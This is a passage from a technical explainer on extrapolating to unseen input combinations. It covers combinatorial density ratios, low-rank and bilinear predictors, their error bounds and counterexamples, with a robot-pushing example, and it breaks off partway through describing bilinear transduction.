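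To prove the bound, one first checks that the predicted top-left block still has rank $p$. An error of size $\epsilon$ can lower a singular value by at most $\epsilon$, so at least half of $\sigma_p(M^\star_{11})$ remains. Both tables therefore obey the formula $D = CA^{\dagger}B$, and their difference comes from errors in its three factors. Writing $\sigma$ for $\sigma_p(M^\star_{11})$, errors in the bottom-left and top-right blocks contribute at most $5\epsilon M/\sigma$ together, and the error in the pseudoinverse contributes at most $2\epsilon M^2/\sigma^2$. Since $M$ is at least $\sigma$, the total is at most $7\epsilon M^2/\sigma^2$, which is within the stated bound. (The printed proof has 5/2 where the calculation gives 5, and 4 where a sharper inequality for matrices of equal rank gives 2. The constant 8 survives both changes.)

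Shah and colleagues had proved a similar bound on the largest error in any single cell. The version above bounds the sum of squared errors instead, which makes it easy to convert into a statement about risk.

### The coverage condition

The robot's masses and distances vary continuously, so its inputs do not form a finite table. Netanyahu and colleagues replace the two groups of rows with two distributions of the first component, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and the two groups of columns with two distributions of the second, $V_1$ and $V_2$. Each of the four blocks is then a product distribution, $D_{i\otimes j}$, with the first component drawn from $W_i$ and the second drawn independently from $V_j$.

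The test distribution has a combinatorial density ratio bounded by $\kappa$ if one can choose the four component distributions so that, for every event $A$,

$$D_{1\otimes 1}(A) + D_{1\otimes 2}(A) + D_{2\otimes 1}(A) \le \kappa\, D_{\text{train}}(A)$$

$$D_{\text{test}}(A) \le \kappa\,\big[D_{1\otimes 1}(A) + D_{1\otimes 2}(A) + D_{2\otimes 1}(A) + D_{2\otimes 2}(A)\big]$$

The first line requires training to cover three of the blocks. The second allows test inputs from all four. For the robot, the natural choice is:

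| | Near goals ($V_1$) | Far goals ($V_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Light objects ($W_1$) | 50% of training | 30% of training |
| Heavy objects ($W_2$) | 20% of training | test only |

Suppose that light masses have the same distribution whether the goal is near or far, that near distances have the same distribution for light and heavy objects, and that mass and distance are independent within each cell. Heavy-near pushes make up a fifth of the training distribution and all of $D_{2\otimes 1}$, so the first line requires a $\kappa$ of 5. The other two cells require only 2 and 3.3. If every test push sends a heavy object to a far goal, with its mass drawn from $W_2$ and its distance independently from $V_2$, the second line requires a $\kappa$ of only 1. The same $\kappa$ must satisfy both lines, so it is 5.

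Simchowitz and colleagues state the condition with separate constants for training and test, and compare each of the three covered blocks with the training distribution individually. Their training constant is the same as in the first line above when the blocks do not overlap, as here. If the blocks overlap, the sum can require a constant up to three times as large.

They also work out the training constant for a finite table whose known cells are all equally likely. If the first group contains half the rows and half the columns, the four blocks are equal and the constant is 3. If it contains only a tenth of each, the top-left block is a small part of the training data and the constant rises to 19. If it contains nine tenths of each, only 1% of the table is missing, but the constant is still 11 because the top-right and bottom-left blocks are small parts of the training data. The constant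 reflects the smallest covered block's share of the training data and doesn't directly measure how much of the table is missing.

Training does not require the locations of the blocks. Only the guarantee uses them, and one valid choice of blocks is enough. The choice can affect the guarantee's strength because it determines both $\kappa$ and the properties of the top-left block.

*Compositional Conservatism* (2024) points out that the condition implies that the training components cover the test components. The converse is false, so a gap-free plot of each component on its own does not show that the condition is met. If a robot sent light objects only to near goals and heavy objects only to far ones, it would have data on every mass and every distance, but two of the four mass-distance blocks would be empty.

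### Why an infinite density ratio need not matter

For the robot, the ordinary density ratio is infinite, because no training push sends a heavy object to a far goal. The combinatorial ratio instead relates the training and test distributions through the four blocks. Ordinary density-ratio arguments bound the error on the three covered blocks in terms of the training error, and the test error in terms of the error on all four blocks. The step from the three covered blocks to the fourth relies on the low rank of the true function, because the training data don't cover the fourth block.

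The combinatorial condition can fail even when the ordinary one holds. Suppose the distance to a robot's goal is always 100 centimetres per kilogram of mass, in both training and testing. The training and test distributions are identical, so the ordinary ratio is 1 and the training risk equals the test risk. But all the inputs lie on a diagonal line, and a product distribution can stay on that line only if it puts all its probability on one point. No choice of blocks covers the test distribution, so the combinatorial ratio is infinite. An engineer can use whichever ratio is finite.

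*Matrix Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2023) replaces the ordinary ratio in a similar way when it evaluates a new policy from records of an old one. Its measure of how much the policies differ can stay finite even if the new policy takes actions that the old one never took. In one example, the ordinary coefficient is infinite but the method still has a meaningful error bound.

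### Bilinear predictors

To use low rank with continuous inputs, one needs a predictor that is itself of low rank. A bilinear predictor has the form

$$\hat h(w, v) = \langle \hat f(w), \hat g(v)\rangle = \hat f_1(w)\hat g_1(v) + \dots + \hat f_p(w)\hat g_p(v)$$

The predictor turns the first component $w$ into a list of $p$ numbers and the second component $v$ into another list of $p$ numbers, then multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results. The two functions that produce the lists, $\hat f$ and $\hat g$, are called embeddings. They can be neural networks of any complexity, but mass and distance are combined only in the final sum of products. For any finite set of masses and any finite set of distances, the predictions therefore form a table of rank at most $p$.

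The friction law needs $p = 1$, with $f(m) = m$ and $g(d) = 25d$. Adding the constant starting term requires $p = 2$, with $f(m) = (m, 1)$ and $g(d) = (25d, 100)$. The embeddings are not unique, since doubling $f$ and halving $g$ leaves every prediction the same.

Low rank is a real restriction on the true function. Shah and colleagues show that any bounded-slope function of two bounded components can be written as a sum of products, but the sum may have infinitely many terms. The theorem below assumes that the sum has exactly $p$ terms, and guarantees for functions of only approximately low rank need further conditions.

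### The guarantee

The theorem covers squared error. Suppose that the true function $h_\star = \langle f_\star, g_\star\rangle$ and the predictor $\hat h$ are both bilinear with lists of length $p$, and that the combinatorial density ratio is at most $\kappa$. Two more quantities describe the true function:

- $M^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared output, $\mathbb{E}[h_\star^2]$, in each of the four blocks.
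- $\sigma^2$ measures how varied the embeddings are in the top-left block:

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_p\big(\mathbb{E}_{W_1}[f_\star f_\star^\top]\big)\;\sigma_p\big(\mathbb{E}_{V_1}[g_\star g_\star^\top]\big)$$

Each expectation is a $p \times p$ table of the average products of pairs of embedding entries, and $\sigma_p$ picks out its smallest singular value. If $\sigma^2$ is positive, then

$$R(\hat h; D_{\text{test}}) \le \kappa^2\left(1 + 64\,\frac{M^4}{\sigma^4}\right) R(\hat h; D_{\text{train}}) \quad\text{whenever}\quad R(\hat h; D_{\text{train}}) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{4\kappa}$$

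With the starting term included, the table for the masses has entries $\mathbb{E}[m^2]$, $\mathbb{E}[m]$, $\mathbb{E}[m]$ and 1, and its determinant is the variance of the light masses. If all the light objects weighed the same, the variance and $\sigma^2$ would be zero and there would be no guarantee. This is the continuous version of the two nearly equal rows. Under the pure friction law, the table is the single number $\mathbb{E}[m^2]$, so one light mass is enough for a guarantee.

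The definition of $\sigma^2$ as a product comes from the appendix of *Learning to Extrapolate*. The main text instead defines $\sigma^2$ as a lower bound on the smaller of the two singular values, then substitutes it into the appendix theorem as if the definitions agreed. The difference matters when the embeddings are small. If both singular values are 0.01, the main-text $\sigma^2$ is 0.01 but the product is 0.0001. With $M = 1$, $M^4/\sigma^4$ is then 10,000 under the main-text definition and 100 million under the appendix definition. The proof supports the product, which also has the advantage of staying the same when one doubles $f_\star$ and halves $g_\star$.

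The proof reduces the continuous problem to the table bound:

1. The first coverage inequality and the ordinary density-ratio lemma show that the risks on the three covered blocks add up to at most $\kappa R(\hat h; D_{\text{train}})$. Call this limit $\epsilon^2$.
2. Suppose for now that each component has finitely many values. Write each block as a table in which the cell for $w_a$ and $v_b$ contains $h(w_a, v_b)$ times the square root of that pair's probability in the block. Squaring and adding the differences between the predicted and true tables then gives exactly the risk on the block. The weights multiply whole rows and whole columns, so the rank is still at most $p$.
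3. The $p$-th singular value of the true top-left table is at least $\sigma$, because the table is a product of two factors, one for each embedding. The table bound therefore limits the risk on the fourth block to $64\epsilon^2 M^4/\sigma^4$. The 64 is the square of the earlier 8.
4. For continuous components, replace the embeddings with step functions, which take only finitely many values. The previous steps apply to these, and a limiting argument extends the result to the original embeddings.
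5. The second coverage inequality limits the test risk to $\kappa$ times the sum of the risks on all four blocks. The three covered blocks contribute at most $\kappa^2 R(\hat h; D_{\text{train}})$ and the fourth at most $64\kappa^2 R(\hat h; D_{\text{train}})\,M^4/\sigma^4$. Adding them gives the theorem.

If the output has several coordinates, such as the direction and strength of a shove, the argument applies to each one separately.

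The limit on the training risk only ensures that the predicted top-left table keeps its rank. Netanyahu and colleagues remark that this limit is a mild restriction, since the bound would be useless anyway for a predictor with a higher training risk.

### How loose the bound is

The most favourable case is a table of ones, which Simchowitz and colleagues use as an example. It has rank one and constant embeddings, so $M = \sigma = 1$. With four equal blocks and all known cells equally likely, $\kappa$ is 3 and the multiplier is 9 × (1 + 64) = 585. The theorem applies if the training risk is at most 1/12.

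A rank-one predictor that fits the three known blocks exactly must have $\hat f$ equal to some constant $c$ and $\hat g$ equal to $1/c$. It therefore also predicts 1 in the missing block, so its test risk is zero, as the theorem implies.

When errors are small, the theorem's bound is far larger than the actual error on the missing block. Suppose a predictor outputs 0.99 throughout the top-left block and 1.01 in the other two known blocks. Because its table has rank one, its output in the missing block is 1.01² / 0.99, or about 1.030. The squared error there is about 0.0009, roughly 9 times the 0.0001 in the known blocks. For small errors, no rank-one predictor can do much worse than this on the missing block of this table.

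Part of the gap between 9 and 585 comes from using one $\kappa$ for two purposes. If the test inputs are spread evenly over the missing block, the test constant is 1. (The worked example of Simchowitz and colleagues gives a value below 1, which violates their own assumption.) Keeping the two constants separate and dropping the covered blocks from the test risk reduces the multiplier to 64 × 3, or 192. The rest of the gap comes from the table bound, which assumes the errors in all the factors are as large and as badly aligned as possible.

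Higher ranks make the multiplier larger. The average squared output in the top-left block is at least $p\sigma^2$, so $M^4/\sigma^4$ is at least $p^2$. With four equal blocks and a rank of 10, the multiplier is at least 57,609.

The guarantee is even weaker for the robot, even though its friction law has rank one. If light masses are uniform from 0.1 to 0.5 kilograms, heavy ones from 0.5 to 1, near goals from 10 to 30 centimetres and far ones from 30 to 60, then $\sigma$ is about 167 mJ, $M$ is 875 mJ and $\kappa$ is 5. These values give a multiplier of about 1.2 million. To guarantee a root-mean-square error of 10% of the typical heavy-far energy, the robot would need a training error of about 0.08 mJ. A direct calculation for this law gives a worst-case multiplier of about 98 when errors are small, so a training error of around 9 mJ would be enough.

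| Case | Multiplier in the theorem | Worst case for small errors |
|---|---|---|
| Table of ones, four equal blocks | 585 | about 9 |
| Robot with the friction law | about 1.2 million | about 98 |

An engineer therefore shouldn't use the multiplier to forecast the test error. A large multiplier doesn't mean the predictor will fail, and of two systems, the one with the smaller multiplier won't necessarily do better.

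The form of the bound is more useful than its size, because the whole bound is proportional to the training risk. If more data and a better fit bring the training risk to zero, the test risk must also go to zero, even if every test input is a new combination. The earlier split of the test risk left a term such as $B/11$ for test inputs outside the training support, and no amount of training data could reduce that term.

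The bound can also help decide which data to collect. The robot's $\kappa$ is 5 because only 20% of the training pushes send heavy objects to near goals. Dividing the pushes equally among the three cells would lower $\kappa$ to 3 without adding any heavy-far pushes. If the arm has a starting cost, the engineer should also choose light objects with clearly different masses, since this raises $\sigma$.

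*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to robots that choose among several good ways of doing a task, so the predictor has to reproduce a distribution of movements rather than a single one. The error on new goals is again at most the training error times a factor that depends on the problem. The paper uses this bound to derive two checks to make before deployment. Error on held-out examples from the training distribution helps to choose among trained predictors, and a measure of coverage helps to identify the new goals on which the chosen predictor is likely to be reliable.

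Neither check can establish that the true function has low rank in the missing block. Data from the known cells can sometimes show that a proposed rank is wrong, as when the rank-one rule gave both 1,000 and 1,260 for the same push. But if heavy objects tip over only on long pushes, no data from the three known blocks will reveal it. The theorem also does not cover an ordinary network that takes mass and distance together, because nothing forces such a network's predictions to have low rank.

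## Counterexamples and other conditions: how much coverage and structure are needed

If heavy objects tip over only on long pushes, the robot can match its training data perfectly and still misjudge every long push of a heavy object. Simchowitz and colleagues reduce this failure to a table of ones with a single unusual block. In a companion example, the true table has no unusual block, but the predictor has higher rank than the true table and still makes wrong predictions.

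### A feature that appears only in the missing block

Suppose a table has four equal blocks. Rows in the first group have the embedding $(1, 0)$, rows in the second have $(1, a)$, and the columns follow the same rule. The true value is then 1 in the three training blocks and $1 + a^2$ in the missing block. For the robot, $a^2$ would be the extra energy when an object tips.

A predictor that outputs 1 everywhere has zero training risk. It is off by $a^2$ in every cell of the missing block, so its squared error there is $a^4$. Averaged over the whole table, which is the test distribution in this example, the risk is $a^4/4$. The paper prints the error before squaring. If $a$ is 2, the true value in the missing block is 5, the squared error is 16, and the risk over the whole table is 4.

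The exact-rank bound does not apply, because the whole table has rank two and its top-left block has only rank one. Simchowitz and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption they call "change of covariance". It requires a constant $\kappa_{\text{cov}}$ such that, for every vector $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{W_2}[(u \cdot f_\star)^2] \le \kappa_{\text{cov}}\, \mathbb{E}_{W_1}[(u \cdot f_\star)^2]$$

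and likewise for the column embeddings. With $u = (0, 1)$, the left side is $a^2$ and the right side is zero, so no constant works. The friction law passes easily. Its row embedding is just the mass, and the average squared mass is 0.58 for heavy objects and 0.10 for light ones, a ratio of 5.6. The ratio for far and near distances is 4.8, so $\kappa_{\text{cov}}$ is 5.6.

A feature can also appear in training and still be useless, if it is absent from the top-left block:

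| | First near goal | Second near goal | Far goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light object | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy object | 2 | 3 | ? |

The heavy row has different values for the two near goals. Only the light row has a value for the far goal, and that value is the same for all three goals, so we can't use it to tell which near goal the far one resembles. The table has rank two whatever number goes in the missing cell.

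*Matrix Completion with Deterministic Sampling* (2018) proves a general version for any pattern of known cells. For each column, the rows with a known cell in that column must together have the same rank as the whole table, counting their true values in every column. The same must hold with rows and columns swapped. If a completion breaks this condition, infinitely many others match the known cells with no higher rank. In the small table, the far column's only known cell is in the light row, which has rank one, so the condition fails if the whole table has a higher rank.

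### Too much rank in the predictor

Now let the true value be 1 everywhere, and let the predictor use embeddings of length two. It gives $(1, 0)$ to rows and columns in the first groups and $(1, 1)$ to those in the second. Its output is 1 in all three training blocks and 2 in the missing block. The training risk is zero, the squared error in the missing block is 1, and the risk over the whole table is 1/4. (The paper prints 1, which is right only for the missing block.)

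Replacing the second embeddings with $(1, c)$ for rows and $(1, d)$ for columns changes the output in the missing block to $1 + cd$, which can be any number. The training data therefore do not help us choose between these predictors, even though the truth has rank one and training covers three of the four blocks.

The guarantee for bilinear predictors does not apply here either. It requires the truth to have as many nonzero singular values in the top-left block as the predictor's embeddings have entries. In that block, the true and the learned embeddings are both $(1, 0)$, so their average products are

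$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

and the second singular value is zero. The paper prints the identity matrix in both places, which contradicts its own statement about the singular value. The slip matters, because with the identity matrix the paper's remedy, described below, would keep both dimensions and the error would remain.

The counterexample shows that such a predictor fits the data, but it doesn't show whether training would find it. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, fitted tables with products of two square matrices, without limiting the rank. They trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the matrix entries to reduce the training error. The outcome depended on whether the known cells were connected, meaning that one can get from any known cell to any other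 by moving along rows and columns, stopping only on known cells.

When the cells were connected and the starting numbers were tiny, training found a completion of the lowest possible rank. It first approached the best rank-one fit, then the best rank-two fit, and stopped adding rank once it matched the data. With larger starting numbers, the completion had a higher rank than necessary. For example, in a four-by-four table with one cell missing and a lowest possible rank of three, it almost always had rank four.

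Results were worse when the known cells were disconnected. One three-by-three table had known corners of 1, 3, 3 and 9 and a known centre of 5. Infinitely many rank-one completions fit these values, but training ended at rank two. The corners and the centre share no row or column, so training split into two independent processes.

The robot's three blocks are connected, so on this evidence, tiny starting numbers would favour the correct constant table over the one with a 2 in the missing block. But Bai and colleagues used small, noise-free tables and plain matrices, and embeddings produced by neural networks may behave differently. In the tipping case, a preference for low rank still leads to the table of ones, which is wrong there.

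### When the rank has no sharp limit

Measured data seldom have an exact rank. One can still write the true function as a sum of products, ordered by their strength in the top-left block. Let $\lambda_i$ be the strength of the $i$-th product, which is the $i$-th singular value of that block after weighting each cell by the square root of its probability. With exact rank $p$, every strength after the $p$-th is zero. Gradual spectral decay means that the strengths shrink steadily without ever reaching zero. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that

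$$\lambda_i \le \frac{C}{i^{\,1+\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the decay exponent. With $C = 1$, the largest strengths allowed are:

| Decay exponent | 1st product | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.00032 | 0.00001 |

A predictor that uses the first $r$ products leaves out the later ones. Raising $r$ leaves out less but adds weaker products, which magnify errors as the corner cell of 0.1 did.

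This trade-off limits what Simchowitz and colleagues can prove about fitting the predictor once. Apart from constants, one term in their bound on the test risk is

$$r^6\, \frac{\left(\sum_{i>r} \lambda_i^2\right)^2}{\lambda_r^2}$$

The sum is the smallest squared error that $r$ products can achieve on the top-left block. The factor $r^6$ comes from recovering the separate embeddings when only their product is known. Every strength after the $r$-th is at most $\lambda_r$, so the sum of squares is at most $\lambda_r$ times the plain sum. The term is therefore at most

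$$r^6 \left(\sum_{i>r} \lambda_i\right)^2 \le \frac{C^2}{\gamma^2}\, r^{\,6-2\gamma}$$

This shrinks as $r$ grows only if $\gamma$ is greater than 3. Doubling $r$ divides it by four when $\gamma$ is 4, but multiplies it by four when $\gamma$ is 2. The threshold comes from the proof, and nobody has shown that a single fit must fail below it.

The proof also requires a well-conditioned solution, meaning that the weakest product in the learned predictor is not much weaker than the $r$-th true product. Simchowitz and colleagues can guarantee this only when the strengths of the true products drop sharply after the $r$-th.

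Their remedy is a double-stage procedure:

1. **Overfit.** Fit embeddings that are much longer than the final ones will be. Very little of the true function is then left out of the top-left block.
2. **Reduce the rank.** Apply these embeddings to unlabelled pairs from the top-left block and estimate the strength of each product. Cut the list after a product that is still above a chosen threshold and is followed by a clear relative drop.
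3. **Distil.** Train new, shorter embeddings on fresh labelled examples from all the training data. At the same time, train them to reproduce the reduced predictor's outputs on unlabelled top-left pairs, with a heavy weight on this second task.

Let $r_{\text{cut}}$ be the largest rank the procedure may keep. With enough data, the test risk is at most a small sampling error plus a constant times $r_{\text{cut}}^{-2\gamma}$, which goes to zero as $r_{\text{cut}}$ grows, for any positive $\gamma$. The first stage makes the top-left error so small that it stays small even when multiplied by powers of $r$.

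The second stage must cut off the strengths somewhere, even though they have no sharp limit. If they are $1/i^2$, the drop from the tenth to the eleventh is only 0.0017 in absolute terms, but 17% in relative terms. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a relative drop is enough to make the truncated table stable under small errors, whereas applying the standard theorem directly would give a result that depends on the absolute drop.

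In the example with too much rank, the second stage finds a strength of zero and keeps one product. A rank-one predictor that fits the three training blocks must then output 1 in the fourth. The procedure can't help with tipping, because it still assumes that every feature of the missing block also appears in the top-left one. Unlike a single fit, it also requires an engineer to be able to draw unlabelled pairs from the top-left block, or from a product distribution that this block covers. For the robot, that only means pairing random light masses with random near distances.

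*Exact Error in Matrix Completion* (2024) uses a different method for missing blocks in approximately low-rank tables, choosing the completion with the smallest sum of singular values. In one example, the missing block holds the outcomes that liver-transplant patients would have had without the operation. The paper finds that the method's error guarantee holds up to a level of irregularity proportional to the size of the table.

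### How many cells each structure needs

In a 10-by-10 table of rank $p$, the smallest L-shaped set of cells that can determine the rest consists of $p$ full rows and $p$ full columns. This set has $p(20 - p)$ cells, which is also the number of free parameters in a table of rank $p$.

| What one knows about the table | Cells needed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Rank three | 51 |
| Rank two | 36 |
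| Rank one | 19 |
| Additive | 19 |

The positions of the known cells matter as well as their number. Each row of a rank-two table has two free numbers even when all the other rows are known, so 36 known cells don't determine a row that contains only one of them. *A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak, 2015) identifies which patterns of known cells leave only finitely many completions of a given rank, and derives efficiently checkable conditions for a unique completion. If the known cells fall at random, a few per column are likely to be enough, and the number needed grows only as the larger of the rank and the logarithm of the column length.

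In an additive table, each cell is the sum of a row number and a column number. Here there are 20 such numbers, but only 19 are free, because adding 5 to every row number and subtracting 5 from every column number leaves the table unchanged. Any 19 cells that link all the rows and columns determine the rest. An additive table is usually also a bilinear table of rank two, which has 36 free numbers in general, so 17 fewer cells are needed if the table is known to be additive.

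More known cells can be less useful if they do not link up. Suppose a robot pushes each of five light objects to each of five near goals, and each of five heavy objects to each of five far goals, giving 50 known cells. Adding 100 mJ to every heavy object's number and subtracting 100 mJ from every far goal's number would leave all 50 unchanged, but would raise every prediction for a heavy object and a near goal by 100 mJ. A single push of a heavy object to a near goal would rule out this shift.

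Additive tables also have no equivalent of the weak corner cell, because filling them in requires no division. With one full row and one full column, each missing cell is the sum of two known cells minus a third. If every known cell has an error of at most 1 mJ, the missing cell is off by at most 3 mJ. But if the 19 known cells instead form a staircase along the diagonal, the cell in the far corner depends on all of them and could be off by 19 mJ.

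*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves a similar result for image classifiers. It assumes that a network represents each image as a sum of vectors, one for each concept, such as shape or colour. With ten shapes and ten colours, 20 of the 100 combinations, two for each shape and two for each colour, can be enough for a linear classifier to handle the other 80. The minimum is 19. The combinations must also connect all the shapes and colours. If they formed five separate groups, each pairing two shapes with the same two colours, every shape would appear in two colours but the differences between the groups would remain unknown.

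*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) does not assume that the components are given. It studies images that are sums of simpler images, each of which depends on its own group of hidden factors. If the simpler images depend on their factors nonlinearly enough, a model that reconstructs the training images exactly also recovers the groups. The model can then generate combinations that never occurred in training. This holds for almost any pattern of training combinations.

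Missing entries can sometimes be predicted even when the known blocks do not form an L. Zheng, De and Kunisky (2026), in *Global Synchronization for Multi-Source Data Integration under Blockwise Missing Patterns*, consider hospitals whose records cover partly overlapping sets of medical concepts. Each hospital supplies one block of a large table of associations between concepts. If the full table has rank $d$ and two hospitals share at least $d$ concepts, one can align their embeddings using the shared concepts, then predict associations that neither hospital recorded. Two hospitals with no shared concepts can be linked through a third. Earlier methods aligned the hospitals along a chain or tree and ignored the remaining overlaps. Zheng and colleagues use all the overlaps at once, which made the alignment more accurate in their tests.

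A related table can further reduce the number of cells needed. *Optimal Transfer Learning for Missing Not-at-Random Matrix Completion* (2025) assumes that the rows and columns of the target table follow the same underlying patterns as those of a source table, mixed in different proportions. For rank $p$, this leaves only $p^2$ mixing numbers unknown. With a complete and exact source table, 1, 4 or 9 well-placed cells would be enough for ranks one, two and three. For example, if the robot already has a full table of energies for a wooden surface, and friction changes every energy by the same factor, one push on steel determines the steel table.

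### Learning an interaction from its noise

If a laboratory has tested two drugs only separately, every test has a zero dose of at least one of them, so the data form an L whose arms are lines. An interaction proportional to the product of the two doses is zero on this L, so it is another feature that appears only in the missing block, where both drugs are given.

Šola and colleagues show that random variation in the responses can make some interactions visible anyway. Their method, Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions, uses the model

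$$Y = \sum_j f_j(X_j) + \sum_k g_k\big(\beta_k \cdot X + h_k(\varepsilon)\big)$$

Each $f_j$ is the separate effect of one variable, each $g_k$ is an interaction, and $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise. The noise is inside $g_k$, where it has the same kind of effect as a change in dose.

In the simplest case, $Y = g(x_1 + x_2 + \varepsilon)$, where $g$ is increasing and each dose is at most 1. When one drug is given alone at dose 1, the argument of $g$ is $1 + \varepsilon$. This exceeds 2 in about 16% of repeats, so the 84th percentile of the response is $g(2)$. The median response when both drugs are given at dose 1 is also $g(2)$, so it can be read from the single-drug data.

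If the noise is added after $g$ is applied, so that $Y = g(x_1 + x_2) + \varepsilon$, the single-drug data determine $g$ only for inputs up to 1, and $g(2)$ could be anything. Much of the noise in a real experiment may be of this kind, since measurement errors arise after the drugs have acted.

The general theorem also assumes that the total interaction increases with $\varepsilon$ and that each interaction involves a different set of at least two variables. Each $g_k$ must be a combination of exponentials and polynomials, but not a polynomial alone. The noise terms $h_k$ must be unbounded and grow at different rates. Under these assumptions and some smoothness conditions, the distributions of single-variable responses determine the response to every combination within the tested ranges.

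The condition on growth rates rules out cases such as

$$e^{t+\varepsilon} + e^{t+\varepsilon^3} = 2e^{t+h(\varepsilon)}, \qquad h(\varepsilon) = \log\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+e^{\varepsilon^3}}{2}$$

Here two interactions produce exactly the same single-variable data as one, so no method could tell them apart. The theorem excludes polynomials, including the robot's friction law, which is mass times distance. But the same law is an exponential when written in terms of the logarithms of mass and distance, and the theorem allows this form if the noise is inside the exponential.

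Šola and colleagues tried the method on two collections of cancer-drug experiments, training on single drugs and testing on pairs. The errors below are mean squared errors in units of the training variance:

| Collection | New method | Additive network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil | 1.05 | 1.68 | 2.52 |
| ALMANAC | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

On the O'Neil data, the new method clearly beat both alternatives, though its squared error was still about as large as the variance of the single-drug responses. On ALMANAC, the additive network, which assumes no interaction, did better. In another test, the method predicted how well small neural networks would perform under new combinations of five training settings. It used 39 examples per task, each with at most one setting changed from a baseline, and had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks.

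These results do not directly test the theorem, because the method's neural networks do not enforce all of the theorem's assumptions. In simulations, the training error also did not indicate which number of interactions would work best on the test data. Šola and colleagues usually set this number to one.

### Borrowing an interaction from another combination

*Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows interactions of any form, but requires training to have covered each one at a more detailed level of description. Its example is an image generator trained on images of peacocks and images of chickens eating rice, but no images of peacocks eating rice. If pecking depends only on the beak and the rice, the chicken images are enough to learn it.

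In their model, a text description determines high-level concepts such as "peacock", which in turn determine lower-level ones such as "beak" and "colourful tail", and finally the image. A concept's parents are the variables that directly influence it. A new combination can be generated correctly if, for every hidden concept, some training combination covered all the values that the concept's parents can take under the new combination. The training combination may differ from concept to concept, so the pecking can be learned from the chicken and the tail from a peacock by itself.

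The condition is easier to meet when each concept has few parents. If pecking depended directly on the whole bird, its parents would be "peacock" and "rice", and only images of peacocks with rice would cover them. For the robot, suppose tipping depends only on an object's shape and the speed of the shove. The robot could then learn when heavy objects tip from fast shoves of light objects with the same shape, even if nobody had pushed a heavy object to a far goal.

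Kong and colleagues also prove that one can recover the hidden concepts and their connections from pairs of texts and images. Besides smoothness, the proof requires that the image preserve all the information in the concepts and that concepts on the same level not influence one another directly. The higher level must also vary enough, which for ten concepts on one level means at least 21 suitably different settings of the level above.

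An image generator based on these ideas, made by further training Stable Diffusion 1.5, scored 79.3 on 1,065 detailed prompts, against 63.2 for the original model. Some of the gain may come from a stronger text-reading component, since an earlier system with that component scored 74.9. The evidence for sparse connections is mixed. Without the training term that discourages overlap between concepts, the score for overall image properties fell from 85.8 to 83.1, but the score for individual objects rose from 85.2 to 86.4. The scores also do not separate combinations that were absent from training from those that were present.

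### Which conditions data can confirm

Conditions on where the data lie are much easier to check than conditions on the true function:

| Condition | What a practitioner can check |
|---|---|
| Known cells link all rows and columns | Everything, by tracing the links |
| Known cells are in the right places for rank $p$ | Everything, once $p$ is chosen |
| Neighbouring blocks share enough items | The number shared, and roughly how much they vary |
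| The table is additive or has rank $p$ | Only whether the known cells agree |
| Product strengths fade quickly | The larger strengths, since noise hides the small ones |
| Noise enters inside the interaction | Whether the model reproduces the spread of single-variable responses |
| Each hidden concept has few, covered parents | Very little: Kong and colleagues call checking the graph on real data challenging |
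| The missing block has no new feature | Nothing, without measurements from that block |

Checking whether a table has an assumed structure takes more cells than fitting that structure. An additive table can fit any 19 linked cells exactly, so those cells can't show whether the true table is additive. A twentieth cell provides one test, because its value can differ from the one the additive fit predicts.

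When the known blocks form an L, the engineer can also test whether the heavy rows, restricted to near goals, are linear combinations of the light rows. In the small table with a heavy row of 2 and 3, the test fails because no multiple of (1, 1) gives (2, 3), so the engineer would know not to trust any prediction for the far goal. In the tipping example, all the known cells are 1, so the test passes, but the prediction is still wrong.

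Only pushes of heavy objects to far goals can reveal that failure. If the object tipped in more than about 26% of such pushes, ten random trials of them would have a more than 95% chance of including at least one tip. Ten trials without a tip would therefore be good evidence against frequent tipping, but weak evidence against tipping in one push in fifty.

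## How an input beyond the training range becomes an unseen combination

The four-block guarantee applies only to inputs with two components, but the distance to a goal is a single number. Netanyahu and colleagues get a second component by expressing the new goal as a training goal plus a difference. For example, if the training goals were 10 to 60 centimetres away, a new goal at 80 centimetres becomes a 50-centimetre goal plus a difference of 30 centimetres.

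Suppose every object weighs 0.4 kilograms and each shove takes 100 mJ to start, so that a push over $d$ centimetres needs $10d + 100$ mJ. Each row of this table starts from a training goal, and each column adds a difference:

| | +0 cm | +10 cm | +30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| 30 cm | 400 | 500 | 700 |
| 50 cm | 600 | 700 | ? |

The eight known cells are all for goals within the training range. Some goals appear twice, since 40 centimetres is both 10 plus 30 and 30 plus 10. In the first two rows, the third column is three times the second minus twice the first. If the table has rank two, the same relation holds in the last row, and the missing cell is 3 × 700 − 2 × 600, or 900 mJ. This is the correct energy for 80 centimetres.

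### The algorithm

Let $x$ be the input whose output we want, $x'$ a training input that serves as its anchor, and $\Delta = x - x'$ the difference between them. The true function does not change when we write it as a function of the two:

$$h_\star(x) = h_\star(x' + \Delta) = \bar h_\star(\Delta, x')$$

A transductive predictor, as Netanyahu and colleagues use the term, takes $\Delta$ and $x'$ as its inputs. Theirs is also bilinear, with one neural network for the embedding $f(\Delta)$ of the difference and another for the embedding $g(x')$ of the anchor. They call the method bilinear transduction. It has a training stage (steps 1 and 2) and a test stage (steps 3 and 4):

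1. Take every ordered pair of different training examples, $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, and treat $x_j$ as the anchor.
2. Adjust the two networks so that the difference and the anchor together predict $y_i$, by minimising

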